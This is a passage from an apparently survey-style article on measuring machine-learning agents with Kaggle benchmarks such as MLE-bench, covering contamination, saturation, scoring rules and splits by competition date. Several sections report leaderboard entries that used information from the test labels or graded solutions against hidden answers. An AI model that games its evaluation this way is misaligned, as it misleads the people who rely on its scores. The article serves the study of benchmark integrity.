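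The K2-Horizon report has a separate section on removing benchmark material from pre-training data, but its description of the Kaggle pipeline does not mention excluding MLE-bench's 75 competitions. Anyone interpreting the models' medal rates should first check whether the pipeline's competitions overlap with those 75. Even if they do not, the models have been trained on tasks in the same format as the test, which many other models have not.

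Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) exclude overlapping tasks in *MLExpert*. They built 154 training tasks from past Kaggle competitions, took another 134 from MLE-Dojo, and added tasks based on scientific papers. A larger model, GLM-5.2, produced most of the example solutions. In the last stage of training, the model learned from its own attempts, with a reward of about 1 for a bronze or silver medal and 2 for gold.

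On MLE-bench Lite, the original model won medals in 37.9% of attempts. General training in coding and tool use raised this to 47.0%, the example solutions raised it to 62.1%, and the final stage raised it to 72.7%. The finished 35-billion-parameter model matched much larger models, such as Kimi-K3, in the same scaffold.

Some of this improvement probably reflects general skill. The trained model beat the published result on five of ten tasks from scientific papers, while the original model beat none. The trained model also did better on tasks in designing algorithms and agent software. But Du and colleagues do not measure how much of the gain on MLE-bench comes from familiarity with Kaggle. Removing the test competitions from the training set may leave related editions in it, and GLM-5.2 may have passed along strategies it had memorized from the test competitions.

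The overlap can also be intentional. *MLE-World* introduces a small language model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, including errors and validation scores, so that an agent can skip some slow runs. Its developers trained it on 497,056 programs written for 17 MLE-bench Lite tasks and tested it on new programs for the same 17 tasks. They removed exact and near copies from the test and disclose that the tasks are shared.

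This design suits a tool for repeated work on known tasks, but it gives the tool a lot of information about them. The trained model predicted validation scores to within 5% for 78% of the test programs, compared with 19% for DeepSeek, a much larger model without this training. A rule that copied the usual result for each task from the training records reached 55%. Much of the advantage over DeepSeek may therefore come from knowing what scores are normal on these tasks. An agent that uses the tool is also not comparable with one that has no earlier information about the tasks.

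### What to record with a score

A designer can check the dataset for direct exposure once, but web access and downloaded files can differ each time an agent runs. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that contamination during a run should be reported with the score, not with the benchmark's release. For a Kaggle agent, a useful record would include the model's training cutoff, any Kaggle tasks in its training, the agent's access to the web and knowledge bases, and every checkpoint the agent downloaded. Someone should also read the logs of medal-winning runs for signs that the agent found or recalled a solution.

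Such records are rare. Two outside reviewers examined 41 model reports and evaluation papers for Angulo and colleagues and found none that addressed all five types of contamination, although the reviewers often disagreed about how to classify individual documents. The proposed reporting form allows "unknown" as an answer, which will often be the only truthful one for models whose developers keep the training data secret.

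## Checking whether the scores have reached their ceiling

A model that has read the winning solutions can score highly without much skill, but a high score may also mean that the tasks have become too easy for current agents. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. To check for saturation, a designer needs to know how high the scores are, how much they differ among the leading agents, and what limits them.

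### Medal rates since 2024

The best agent won medals on 17% of MLE-bench's tasks in late 2024 and on over 60% in early 2026, according to Jin and colleagues. The table below shows this rise. The figures up to January 2026 come from the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues set up in OpenAI's code repository, and include the result of FM Agent, a Baidu system that *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The June figure comes from *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), whose agent had 12 hours instead of the standard 24. The newest figure comes from *Pro² Agent* (2026).

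| Date | Agent | Low | Medium | High | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo with o3 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | FM Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 58.8% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
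| June 2026 | MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.3% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | – | – | – | 76.0% |

Scores on the Low tasks, which include most of the older competitions, leveled off first. Between January and June 2026, the medal rate rose by about five points on Medium tasks and about seven on High tasks, but stayed at 80.3% on Low tasks. That is 53 medals in 66 attempts, since each agent tried the 22 tasks three times. Two other leading agents of early 2026, MARS+ and AIBuildAI, won 52 and 51. Differences this small are almost no evidence of which agent is better.

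Scores on the full benchmark had not reached their ceiling. Pro² Agent won medals in 57 of 75 tasks (76%), 5.3 percentage points more than AIBuildAI-2, the best earlier system in its comparison. However, it had 48 hours per task, twice the standard limit, and was run only once at that limit. The standard error of a 76% medal rate over 75 attempts is about 4.9 points, nearly as large as its lead. Huawei's agent in *ScienceFlow* won medals in 54 tasks, but that total is not comparable because it counts the best of three runs.

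The table leaves out the 78% that an agent called Disarray reached in February 2026. The leaderboard flags Disarray for leakage because its developers disclosed that it had used information from the test labels.

### Why OpenAI paused the leaderboard

LoongFlow, an open-source agent with a medal rate of 62.7%, has the same mark. In February 2026 its developers submitted their results in a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository) titled *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026). A commenter on the request objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate solution against the hidden test answers and used the score to guide its search, which Kaggle's human entrants could not do. Another pointed out that nobody could tell whether agents with unpublished code did the same. A maintainer replied that developers did not have to publish their code or full methods,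 and accepted the entry.

The leakage mark relies on disclosure, so its absence doesn't prove that an agent had no access to test scores. The entries also had different time limits, ranging from 12 to 36 hours, and LoongFlow ran on two GPUs instead of one. *Praxist* (2026), a paper about another agent, compares only systems that its own researchers ran on the same hardware. It leaves out the public leaderboard because the leaderboard's entries follow different conventions.

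OpenAI then paused new submissions. In a pull request to OpenAI's repository, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) refers to a note of 24 April 2026 announcing the pause. Jin and colleagues say the aim was to keep results fair and comparable, partly because some agents used web searches and knowledge bases. Newer results therefore come from papers and unmerged pull requests, with no common place to compare them.

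The pull request from May reports that an agent called Orze won medals on 20 of 22 Lite tasks, or 90.91%. The request was still open in that month's copy of the page, and it describes a single run, although the benchmark calls for three. It also replaces one of the official tasks, New York City taxi fares, with Spaceship Titanic. Orze won gold on Spaceship Titanic but has no medal on taxi fares, which the developers blame on a fault in the grader. On the official list, Orze has 19 confirmed medals, or 86.4%. Disarray also scored 90.91% on Lite, but with information from the test labels.

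### Scores above the medal threshold

When attempts are scored by medal, each counts as one if it reaches the bronze threshold and zero if it doesn't, regardless of the margin. On Dogs vs. Cats Redux, where the bronze threshold is a log loss of 0.0613, agents with losses of 0.061 and 0.005 get the same credit. Once an agent wins a medal in every attempt at a task, further improvement cannot raise its medal rate there.

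Counting medals by colour recovers part of this information and can change which agent looks better. Pro² Agent won 22 bronze, 16 silver and 19 gold medals, so it won gold on 25.3% of tasks. MLEvolve won gold on 34.7%, although its total medal rate was almost 11 points lower. A reader might prefer Pro² Agent for reaching a good standard reliably, or MLEvolve for getting the best possible models. The two agents had different time limits, so neither comparison isolates the effect of their designs.

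A gold medal is also a yes-or-no score, with a higher threshold. In the *MLE-World* experiments, agents won no gold medals on 12 of 17 Lite tasks and no medals at all on nine. One task with a small leaderboard supplied 17 of the 31 golds. It raised every agent version's score by up to 5.9 points without distinguishing between them.

The researchers therefore ranked the versions mainly by the percentage of human entrants they beat. This reversed the order of two versions. One had a gold rate 9.8 percentage points higher than the other, but the average percentage of entrants it beat was 4.4 points lower. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), about a newer language model, also uses the percentage of entrants beaten for MLE-bench Lite. This measure reflects progress below bronze and between bronze and gold, but it cannot distinguish between two agents that both beat every entrant, because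 both score 100%.

### Tasks that every strong agent passes

Suppose that two agents each make one attempt at each of the 22 Lite tasks, and both win medals on the same 15. Those 15 tasks add 68 percentage points to both medal rates, so any difference between the agents must come from the other seven, each worth about 4.5 points.

Even a large gap on seven tasks may be luck. If two agents are equally good and exactly one of them wins a medal on each task, one or the other would win all seven about 1.6% of the time, and at least six about 12.5% of the time. A six-to-one result would appear as a gap of 23 points, but it would not meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance.

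Medals on the oldest Lite tasks already fail to distinguish some agents. Orze won a medal on all ten that ended before 2018, and so did Huawei's agent in at least one of its three runs. Their medal totals differ only on the other 12 tasks, where Orze has nine confirmed medals and Huawei's agent has eight.

The ten old tasks could still separate agents in other ways. Orze won four gold, four silver and two bronze medals on them, so it could have won a higher medal on six. Its lowest results were on bird sounds and Russian text normalisation, which were also hard for the models of 2025. An agent can therefore get full credit in the medal rate for a task without matching the best known result.

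Dropping the ten tasks would save computing time and make the headline figure easier to interpret. An agent that wins medals on all ten and on half of the other 12 has a medal rate of 73% on Lite, but only 50% on the tasks that still distinguish it from other agents. Dropping the ten would not by itself make the comparison more precise, because each remaining task would be worth 8.3 points instead of 4.5, and chance differences would grow by the same factor.

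### Small test sets

Random error also limits what we can conclude from a high score. The standard error of a model's accuracy follows the same formula as that of a medal rate, with test items in place of attempts. The reconstructed test set for Leaf Classification has only 99 images, so at 98% accuracy the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 99), or 1.4 percentage points. On the 594 images of Kaggle's original test set, it would be 0.6 points. Each image in the reconstructed set is worth about one point, so the set can hardly detect a true difference of half a point between two classifiers.

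The competition's real metric is log loss, which makes a single image matter even more. If a model gives the right species a probability of 0.99 for 98 leaves and 0.001 for the last one, its log loss is about 0.080, and the one bad prediction contributes 0.070 of that. The standard error of the log loss is the standard deviation of the losses on individual images divided by √n. Here it is about 0.069, almost as large as the score.

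These errors show how much a model's score might change on a new sample of leaves. Two agents tested on the same 99 images usually do badly on some of the same images, so the error of the difference between their scores can be smaller than their separate errors suggest. To estimate it, a designer can draw 99 images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculate the difference between the agents' scores on that sample. The spread of the differences over a thousand such draws shows how much the result depends on the choice of images.

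Noise matters most where scores on the original leaderboard are close together. Chan and colleagues list three Lite tasks with "very little difference between the top score and the median score": Jigsaw's toxic comments competition and the Tabular Playground competitions of December 2021 and May 2022. A tiny change in a prediction file could move an agent from the middle of those leaderboards to a medal. Orze won gold on the first two and no medal on the third. All three competitions ended in 2018 or later, so newer competitions can have this problem too.

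### A study of 60 benchmarks

The same problem is common outside Kaggle. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both, the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. On a saturated benchmark, those scores are also near the highest level the benchmark allows, while a stagnated benchmark may separate models again when better methods arrive.

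To measure how tightly the leaders are packed, the researchers take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, and calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between the two scores. For a benchmark with *n* test items, they use

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n).

Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, rather than by *n* as in the usual formula, so that the largest benchmarks do not dominate the results. An index near 1 means the gap between the models' scores is small compared with the noise, and an index near 0 means the models are clearly separated.

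Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the researchers' threshold for saturation. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, a modest trend that is not statistically significant by itself. When the researchers analyzed several properties together, age and test set size were the most consistently related to saturation, and benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated.

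The study is only indirect evidence about old Kaggle competitions because it measures age from a benchmark's release. OpenAI released MLE-bench in 2024, but some of its tasks are from 2012. Still, the researchers' explanation, that developers gradually adapt their systems to a fixed target, applies to MLE-bench too. They found no sign that private test sets slow saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had one.

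MLE-bench shows why it is useful to distinguish saturation from stagnation. Without the two entries marked for leakage, the five best results of early 2026 ranged from 61.3% to 64.4%. With 75 tasks, their formula gives an index of 0.98, so the leaders were practically tied. But more than a third of attempts still won no medal, and later results of about 71% and 76% show that agents could still improve. The full benchmark had therefore stagnated for a time but was not saturated.

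### Medals and graded scores on MLE-bench

In November 2026, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested whether a finer score would separate agents better than medals. They rescored published runs of 27 models on 74 MLE-bench tasks. Their saturation index has the same form, exp(−R²), but compares the first and fifth models task by task:

R = n^(1/4) × (average difference per task) / (standard deviation of the differences).

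Because both models attempt the same tasks, this version removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Dong and colleagues also sorted the top ten models into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the top model in the current tier.

Medals separated the top ten models into four tiers, with an index of 0.10. This is good evidence that MLE-bench as a whole could still rank models, but the choice of models matters. By the formula, an index of 0.10 on 74 tasks requires an average gap of about 0.52 standard deviations between the first and fifth models. On the early 2026 leaderboard, first and fifth place were about 15 points apart with the two marked entries included and 3 points apart without them. If the 27 models include Disarray, its use of test labels may have created much of the separation.

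#### How the graded score works

The graded score gives credit for every improvement over the median entrant. For a Kaggle metric, it is

graded score = (agent − median) / (gold − median),

where the terms are the agent's score, the median entrant's score and the gold threshold. Anything at or below the median counts as 0, and anything above 3 counts as 3. On Dogs vs. Cats Redux, the median is 0.1222 and the gold threshold is 0.0388. The agent that scored 0.0551 would receive (0.0551 − 0.1222) / (0.0388 − 0.1222), or 0.80. A perfect log loss of 0 would earn 1.47, so the score still rewards improvement beyond gold.

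On MLE-bench, this finer score made the ranking less clear. The top ten fell into three tiers instead of four, and the index rose to 0.73. A version that gave partial credit up to gold and no further credit beyond it also produced three tiers, with an index of 0.52.

#### Why it helped on ALE-Bench

The opposite happened on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. Dong and colleagues first scored each run by whether it beat the median human. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, the top ten formed a single tier, and the index was 1.00. A graded score split the same ten into three tiers, with an index of 0.03. A score capped at the median human's level still produced only one tier, so the differences that separated the models were above that level.

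On ALE-Bench, 47.8% of runs beat the reference, and the yes-or-no score didn't show by how much. On MLE-bench, only 10.8% of runs beat the gold threshold, so a score that kept rising above it could recover much less information. Medals were also still hard enough to win that they distinguished the models.

The graded score also added noise. Dong and colleagues attribute the blurred ranking to extreme values from some Kaggle metrics. A crowded leaderboard can produce such values. If the median and gold scores differ by only 0.001, an agent that beats the median by 0.003 receives the full 3 points, while an agent just below the median receives nothing. A few such tasks can greatly increase the standard deviation in the formula for R, and the index then rises towards 1 even if the average difference stays the same.

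Taking logarithms of quantities such as running time reduces the influence of extreme values. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total under a linear score but only 11% under a logarithmic one. Many Kaggle metrics have no natural zero, so Dong and colleagues recommend a linear score for them and accept that extreme values will have more influence.

This result may change as agents improve. The 10.8% average includes both strong and weak models, but MLEvolve already won gold in over a third of its attempts. Medals discard more information as the leading agents pass the gold threshold more often.

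### When to retire a task and when to rescore it

A designer can decide task by task by looking at the raw scores of several strong agents with different models and scaffolds.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The supplied files leak answers or leave out information that entrants had | Repair the task and publish the results as a new version |
| A simple baseline scores about as well as the best agents and the best human entrants | Retire the task |
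| All the strong agents win medals, but their raw scores differ by more than the noise | Rescore the task |
| All the strong agents win medals, and their raw scores differ by less than the noise | Enlarge the test set, or retire the task if that is impossible |
| No agent wins a medal | Check for faults, then keep the task and report the share of entrants beaten |

Faulty tasks need repair before their scores are checked, because a fault can create a false ceiling by holding scores down or inflating them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) fixes four MLE-bench tasks without changing their splits or hidden answers. In Predicting Molecular Properties, the original preparation script withheld the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle had given to entrants, so an agent could fail because of the missing files. In Random Acts of Pizza, which ended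 in 2015, one column reveals the outcome, which makes perfect prediction trivial. The repository's maintainers recommend dropping it.

A task should be retired when it has almost no room left for scores to improve. If a default model, the best agents and the best entrants all produce nearly the same predictions, no scoring rule can recover a difference in skill. Medals won by agents are not enough reason to retire a task. Orze won only bronze on Russian text normalisation, for example, so that task can still show whether another agent does better.

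Counting only gold medals is a poor way to rescore MLE-bench. Dong and colleagues tested a similar change on ALE-Bench by raising the standard from the median human to the contest winner. This split the top ten of the later models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task. Using six thresholds per task worked better, separating the later models into three tiers. MLE-bench already has three thresholds, so a designer could award one point for bronze, two for silver and three for gold. Scoring by the share of entrants beaten is more fine-grained and easier to read.

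The reference points for whichever score the designer chooses should be fixed and dated, so that results from different years remain comparable. The designer should also report the old medal rate beside the new score, because the graded score gave a less clear ranking on MLE-bench. Agents that match on quality may still differ in the time and money they use. *ScienceFlow* records the hours and language-model spending its agent needed before its first medal on each task. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately, since a combined score could rank a cheap, mediocre agent above a better one.

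Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to set the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they build it. For a Kaggle task, the conditions could be that three independently developed agents win a medal in every run and that their raw scores are too close to tell apart when the test set is resampled. A task that meets both conditions should no longer count towards the headline medal rate, but it can still serve as a quick check that a new agent works.

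## Splitting older and newer competitions

Benchmark designers can sort competitions into groups before any agent runs and report a separate result for each group. Unlike retiring tasks one at a time, this doesn't require waiting until strong agents have mastered each task. Designers have split the competitions in different ways, such as by a model's training cutoff or by which competitions could have influenced each other.

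### Early comparisons of old and new tasks

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, a set of 15 tasks chosen to vary in difficulty and age. Three use famous research datasets, including CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ogbn-arxiv (scientific papers linked by citations). Two are introductory Kaggle competitions, House Prices and Spaceship Titanic. Another four are Kaggle competitions launched two to ten months before the study, after the tested models' training data ended. The rest include two open research problems. In one of these, BabyLM, the agent trains a language model on only 10 million words.

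The best agent, which ran GPT-4, improved on the supplied baseline in almost 90% of its attempts at ogbn-arxiv, but its success rate on the recent Kaggle challenges and BabyLM was between 0% and 30%. The final version of the benchmark, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), has 13 tasks and tests newer models. Its best agent, based on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average, and success rates ranged from 100% on established datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges.

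Contamination would produce this gap, but the groups differ in other ways too. On CIFAR-10 and ogbn-arxiv, the agent started with a working program and only had to improve it. BabyLM is hard for human researchers as well. The samples were also small. GPT-4 had only eight runs per task in the first study, and an agent that fails all eight could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

*AutoKaggle* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2024) makes a closer comparison, using eight Kaggle competitions with tabular data. It calls a competition "classic" if it began before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and had at least 500 participants. "Recent" competitions began in 2024 or later. The three-month gap between the groups is sensible because a contest that begins close to the cutoff is hard to classify. The classic group covers a much wider period than the older competitions of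 2014–2017, since it includes Titanic, which opened in 2012, and Spaceship Titanic, from 2022.

The researchers ran their own agent, also called AutoKaggle, and AIDE five times on each task, both with GPT-4o. Their main measure, the comprehensive score, gives equal weight to reliability and quality:

comprehensive score = ½ × (share of attempts with a valid submission) + ½ × (average quality of the successful attempts).

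Quality is the competition's own metric if higher values are better, and 1 / (1 + error) if lower values are better. The table gives the averages for each group. AutoKaggle's quality figures come from rearranging the formula.

| Result | Classic | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| AutoKaggle, valid submissions | 90% | 75% |
| AutoKaggle, quality of successful attempts | 0.784 | 0.849 |
| AutoKaggle, comprehensive score | 0.842 | 0.800 |
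| AIDE, valid submissions | 50% | 65% |
| AIDE, comprehensive score | 0.643 | 0.640 |

AutoKaggle's lower score on recent tasks comes entirely from failed submissions. When it submitted a valid file, its average quality score was higher on the recent tasks than on the classic ones, although the tasks use different metrics, so the averages are only roughly comparable. It submitted valid files 18 times out of 20 on the classic tasks and 15 out of 20 on the recent ones. A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 20% of the time. AIDE, with the same model, submitted valid files more often on the recent tasks.

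Li and colleagues conclude that their agent can handle new competitions. The results support this and are some evidence that the agent does not rely heavily on memorised solutions. But four simple tasks per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect of memorisation. The measure also gives half its weight to producing valid files, so it would be poor at detecting whether the agent had remembered a winning idea.

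### Adding a few new contests to an old benchmark

An easier approach is to keep an existing benchmark and add some newer tasks. *AutoMind* used 15 tasks from MLE-bench and added two contests from 2024, because language models had probably seen the MLE-bench tasks in training. In one contest, part of that year's KDD Cup, entrants looked for papers wrongly attributed to an author. In the other, BELKA, they predicted which small molecules bind to certain proteins.

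The next table shows results averaged over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. AutoMind can search a collection of research papers and 3,237 forum posts about Kaggle solutions. The middle row shows its results without that collection.

| Agent | 15 MLE-bench tasks: share of entrants beaten | KDD Cup 2024: AUC | BELKA: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 36% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| AutoMind without the collection | 33% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
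| AutoMind | 41% | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The columns use different measures, so the table cannot show whether the agents did worse on the new contests. Reporting the share of entrants the agents beat in each new contest would have allowed at least a rough comparison. The KDD Cup scores are low in absolute terms, since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The new contests do help answer the narrower question of whether AutoMind's collection is useful only on tasks the model already knows. The collection improved results on both new contests as well as on the MLE-bench tasks. In the BELKA run that the paper describes in detail, the agent built a neural network based on two published papers about predicting how drugs bind to their targets, while AIDE used boosted trees. This looks like a useful application of outside knowledge, although two contests are too few to estimate how large the benefit usually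 is.

To tell whether a contest was new to a model, a reader needs the model's training cutoff as well as the contest's date. DeepSeek released the tested version of DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025, after both contests had ended, so its training data could have included material from them.

### Separating tasks by influence

An agent can also learn about a task from material its developers supply, such as advice drawn from other competitions. A training cutoff doesn't control for this. Jin and colleagues designed MLE-InsightBench, published in October 2026, to address this problem.

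They started with Kaggle competitions launched in 2020 or later and left out playground contests. Each competition needed a downloadable dataset and a gold-medal solution in Python that used no outside data. Of the 191 that qualified, they removed 18 that involved no machine learning, such as optimisation puzzles. They then used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers and grouped competitions whose lists were similar. They dropped an audio group, which had no suitable test task, and five other competitions. This left 160 competitions in 12 domains, such as medical images, quantitative finance and sports tournaments.

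Each domain has one target, the competition on which the researchers test agents. The other 148 competitions are sources, from which an agent may receive advice. Jin and colleagues first ruled out as targets any competitions that were hard to reproduce or whose published solutions took more than 25.5 minutes to run on average. They then chose the competition with the fastest solutions from the most recent year that had an eligible one. Eight of the 12 targets began in 2025. Others, including 2023 contests on protein function and on the energy use of households with solar panels, are older because no later competition in their domain was eligible.

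#### Why a task's name is not enough

The rule for sources is that no target may have influenced them. Suppose that we draw an arrow from each competition to every later one that built on it, either as a new edition or by reusing its solutions. The descendants of a target are all the competitions that can be reached by following arrows from it. The permitted sources for a target *t* are then

sources(t) = all competitions − t − descendants of t.

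The two AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes show how the influence rule differs from excluding a target by name. If the first prize is the target, a filter by name still leaves its winning code available in a notebook from the second, whereas the influence rule removes both competitions. If the second prize is the target, the first can stay, because entrants in the second could study it too.

A purely chronological rule, which removes every source newer than the target, would also block the reused code. Jin and colleagues rejected it because it discards too much. If a domain's target is from 2023, the rule would remove every source from 2024 and 2025, even those unrelated to the target.

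The influence rule keeps more sources but depends on people finding the connections. New editions and copied code are easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell that the winner of a 2025 contest got an idea from a 2023 forum post and did not mention it. The chronological rule would exclude that case automatically, so a designer with plenty of sources may prefer it.

Neither rule removes what the language model learned in training. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen solutions to the targets, and say that choosing recent targets reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Their main comparison tests the same agent with and without advice. Prior exposure affects both versions, so the size of the improvement is more trustworthy than the scores.

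### What each rule controls

A designer can separate tasks by the tools available at the time, the model's training cutoff, influence between tasks, or difficulty, and each of these rules deals with a different problem.

| Rule | Information needed | What it controls | What it leaves open | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool era | Release dates of the main tools for each type of data | The agent's technical advantage over the original entrants | Exposure to published solutions | When an important new tool appears |
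| Training cutoff | The model's cutoff and each competition's start date | Most exposure to the task during training | Difficulty, and ideas from earlier editions | With every new model |
| Influence | Links between editions, and reused code | Leaks through advice, stored experience or training tasks | Anything the model learned from other text | When new sources are added |
| Difficulty | Engineers' ratings or baseline scores | An unequal mix of easy and hard tasks | Exposure and tool advantages | When methods improve |

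A rule that splits competitions by the tools available at the time needs a different date for each type of data. For text, a natural boundary is October 2018, when Google released BERT. Spooky Author Identification came before it, and Google QUEST, a 2020 contest on rating questions and answers, came after. That date makes less sense for images and tables, because entrants had pretrained image networks and XGBoost well before then. Dividing all of Kaggle at the end of 2017 therefore separates text tasks by their tools fairly well, but image and table tasks much less well.

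A cutoff rule also reduces the tool problem, because people who enter a competition after a model's training cutoff have most of the tools that appear in the model's training data. That makes it the best single rule for choosing test tasks. The rule has to use the competition's start date, because entrants publish code and discussions while a competition is running. If a competition began before the cutoff and ended after it, the training data may include some of that material.

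Difficulty is the hardest of the four to measure. MLE-bench uses engineers' estimates of working time, while *AutoMind* uses DeepSeek-V3 to score its 15 tasks for complexity on a five-point scale. MLSP 2013 Birds, which MLE-bench rates as Low, tied with LMSYS Chatbot Arena from 2024 for the highest complexity score, 4.0. A patent-matching contest from 2022 and two tasks from 2015 scored 3.5 or less. The two methods measure different things, since a task can be quick for an expert and still need a complicated plan. A designer should therefore state who rated the tasks and by what criterion, and check the ratings against the scores of simple baselines.

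The rules can be combined. The training cutoff determines which tasks count as new, the influence rule determines what else the agent may see, and difficulty ratings help match new tasks with similar older ones. The tool era affects how much weight to give a rank among the original entrants.

### The costs of relying on recent tasks

#### Few tasks and wide error bars

Yao counts 27 Kaggle competitions that awarded medals in 2024. If a model's training cutoff is a year old, a benchmark designer has about that many candidates, and some will have data that is unavailable or too large. Contests outside Kaggle add only a few more. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which uses competitions held at machine-learning conferences, has seven tasks.

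With so few tasks, a single result can change the average a lot. An agent running GPT-4o averaged 5.4 points on the seven tasks in *MLRC-Bench*. It scored 47.5 on rainfall prediction and between −18.0 and 10.4 on the others. Without rainfall prediction, its average would have been −1.6.

A comparison of old and new tasks needs enough of both. If an agent's medal rate is p₁ on n₁ older tasks and p₂ on n₂ recent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference is

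√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Suppose the rates are 80% and 50%, with ten tasks in each group. The standard error of the 30-point difference is about 20 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −10 to 70. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a designer would need about 36 tasks in each group, which is more than the total number of medal competitions on Kaggle in 2024.

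Running each task more often helps less than one might expect, because some tasks are simply easier for the agent than others. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√((B + W/m) / n),

where B is the variance between the tasks' true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. For 12 tasks with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, one run per task gives a standard error of 14.4 points, six runs give 11.8, and an unlimited number would still leave 11.2. Additional runs are useful for comparing two agents on the same 12 tasks, which is how Jin and colleagues use their six. They cannot make 12 tasks represent all new competitions.

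#### Harder for other reasons

A low score on a new task doesn't show that the agent relied on memory for the old ones. The energy contest in MLE-InsightBench illustrates another cause of low scores. Entrants had to predict how much electricity Estonian customers would produce and use each hour. Kaggle supplied the test data one day at a time, and the latest actual figures were always two days old.

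In one run, the agent wrote a program that relied on figures from two hours earlier. This worked on the training data, where the average error was 29. On the test, the figures were missing, the program replaced them with zeros, and the error rose to 234. After the agent received general advice from other competitions, including a warning to test under the same delays as in real use, its average error over six runs fell from 228 to 65. None of the same-domain competitions that supplied advice was about energy. The agent's original failure was at least partly due to the contest's format, which most older competitions did not share.

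The targets also vary a lot in difficulty. On Image Matching 2025, in which entrants work out where photographs were taken from, a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 42.8 without advice, just below the gold threshold of 43.3. On POG Series S01E01, its average error was 0.026, much worse than the median entrant's 0.017. If a designer had picked only one of these tasks, their conclusion about how well the agent handles newer contests would have depended heavily on which one.

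Selection can also lower difficulty. Jin and colleagues preferred targets with fast solutions to keep the experiment feasible, and left out contests with huge datasets. Their targets may therefore be easier or require less compute than typical recent competitions.

#### A cutoff that expires

A competition stops counting as recent once a model's training data extends past it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues described their new Kaggle challenges as unavailable when the models were trained. The final version of their paper, in 2024, said only that the challenges were "potentially" created after training, because it tested different models on the same tasks. All the competitions in MLE-bench had ended by August 2024, so it has no recent tasks for a model whose training data runs to 2025.

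Chan and colleagues suggest adding new Kaggle competitions regularly. This keeps the test current, but scores from different years then come from different tasks. To make them comparable, a designer can run last year's agents on the new tasks, or keep some of the old tasks and report scores on those separately.

Expired tasks can also help to measure contamination. Take two models, one with a training cutoff before a group of competitions and the other with a cutoff after it. The newer model may do better because it is more capable or because it has read about the competitions. A second group, which began after both cutoffs, shows how much of the improvement comes from general ability:

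exposure effect = (newer model's gain on the first group) − (newer model's gain on the second group).

If the newer model's medal rate is 25 points higher on the first group and 15 points higher on the second, the estimated effect of exposure is the difference, 10 points. Both models need the same scaffold, and the groups should be similar in difficulty. With only a handful of tasks in each group, the estimate will again be very uncertain.

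### Using older tasks for development and training

Older competitions are well suited to repeatedly testing and adjusting an agent during development. Many have small datasets, and it doesn't matter much if the model already knows the competitions, as long as nobody presents the scores as evidence of ability on new tasks. MLE-bench's seven practice tasks let developers improve an agent without tuning it to the test tasks, but an agent adjusted on them for months may still end up good mainly at those seven.

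MLE-Dojo has a much larger split. Qiang and colleagues combined 68 tasks from MLE-bench, 74 from the DSBench benchmark and 75 they prepared themselves. After removing duplicates, they assigned 150 tasks to training and 50 to evaluation. A model can practise on the training tasks and learn from its scores.

For evaluation, the researchers preferred tasks that earlier benchmarks had often used, regardless of date, and added others to cover more domains. This makes results easier to compare with earlier papers. But it also means the test contains many of the tasks that models are most likely to have seen, including the 22 from MLE-bench Lite.

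The eight models tested on MLE-Dojo beat an average of 44% of entrants on the Lite tasks, 32% on the other tabular tasks, 29% on language tasks and 26% on image tasks. The Lite tasks are the best known, but MLE-bench selected them for their low complexity, so familiarity is only one possible explanation for the higher score on them. To test new ability, it would be better to train on the well-known tasks and evaluate on the newest ones.

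Developers who train on older tasks should also apply the influence rule by keeping later editions of test competitions out of the training set. They should also include some tasks with a modern format. An agent developed only on competitions from 2014 to 2017 would have practised mostly on complete test tables and might fail when data arrives day by day, as in the energy contest.

### A worked split of 20 competitions

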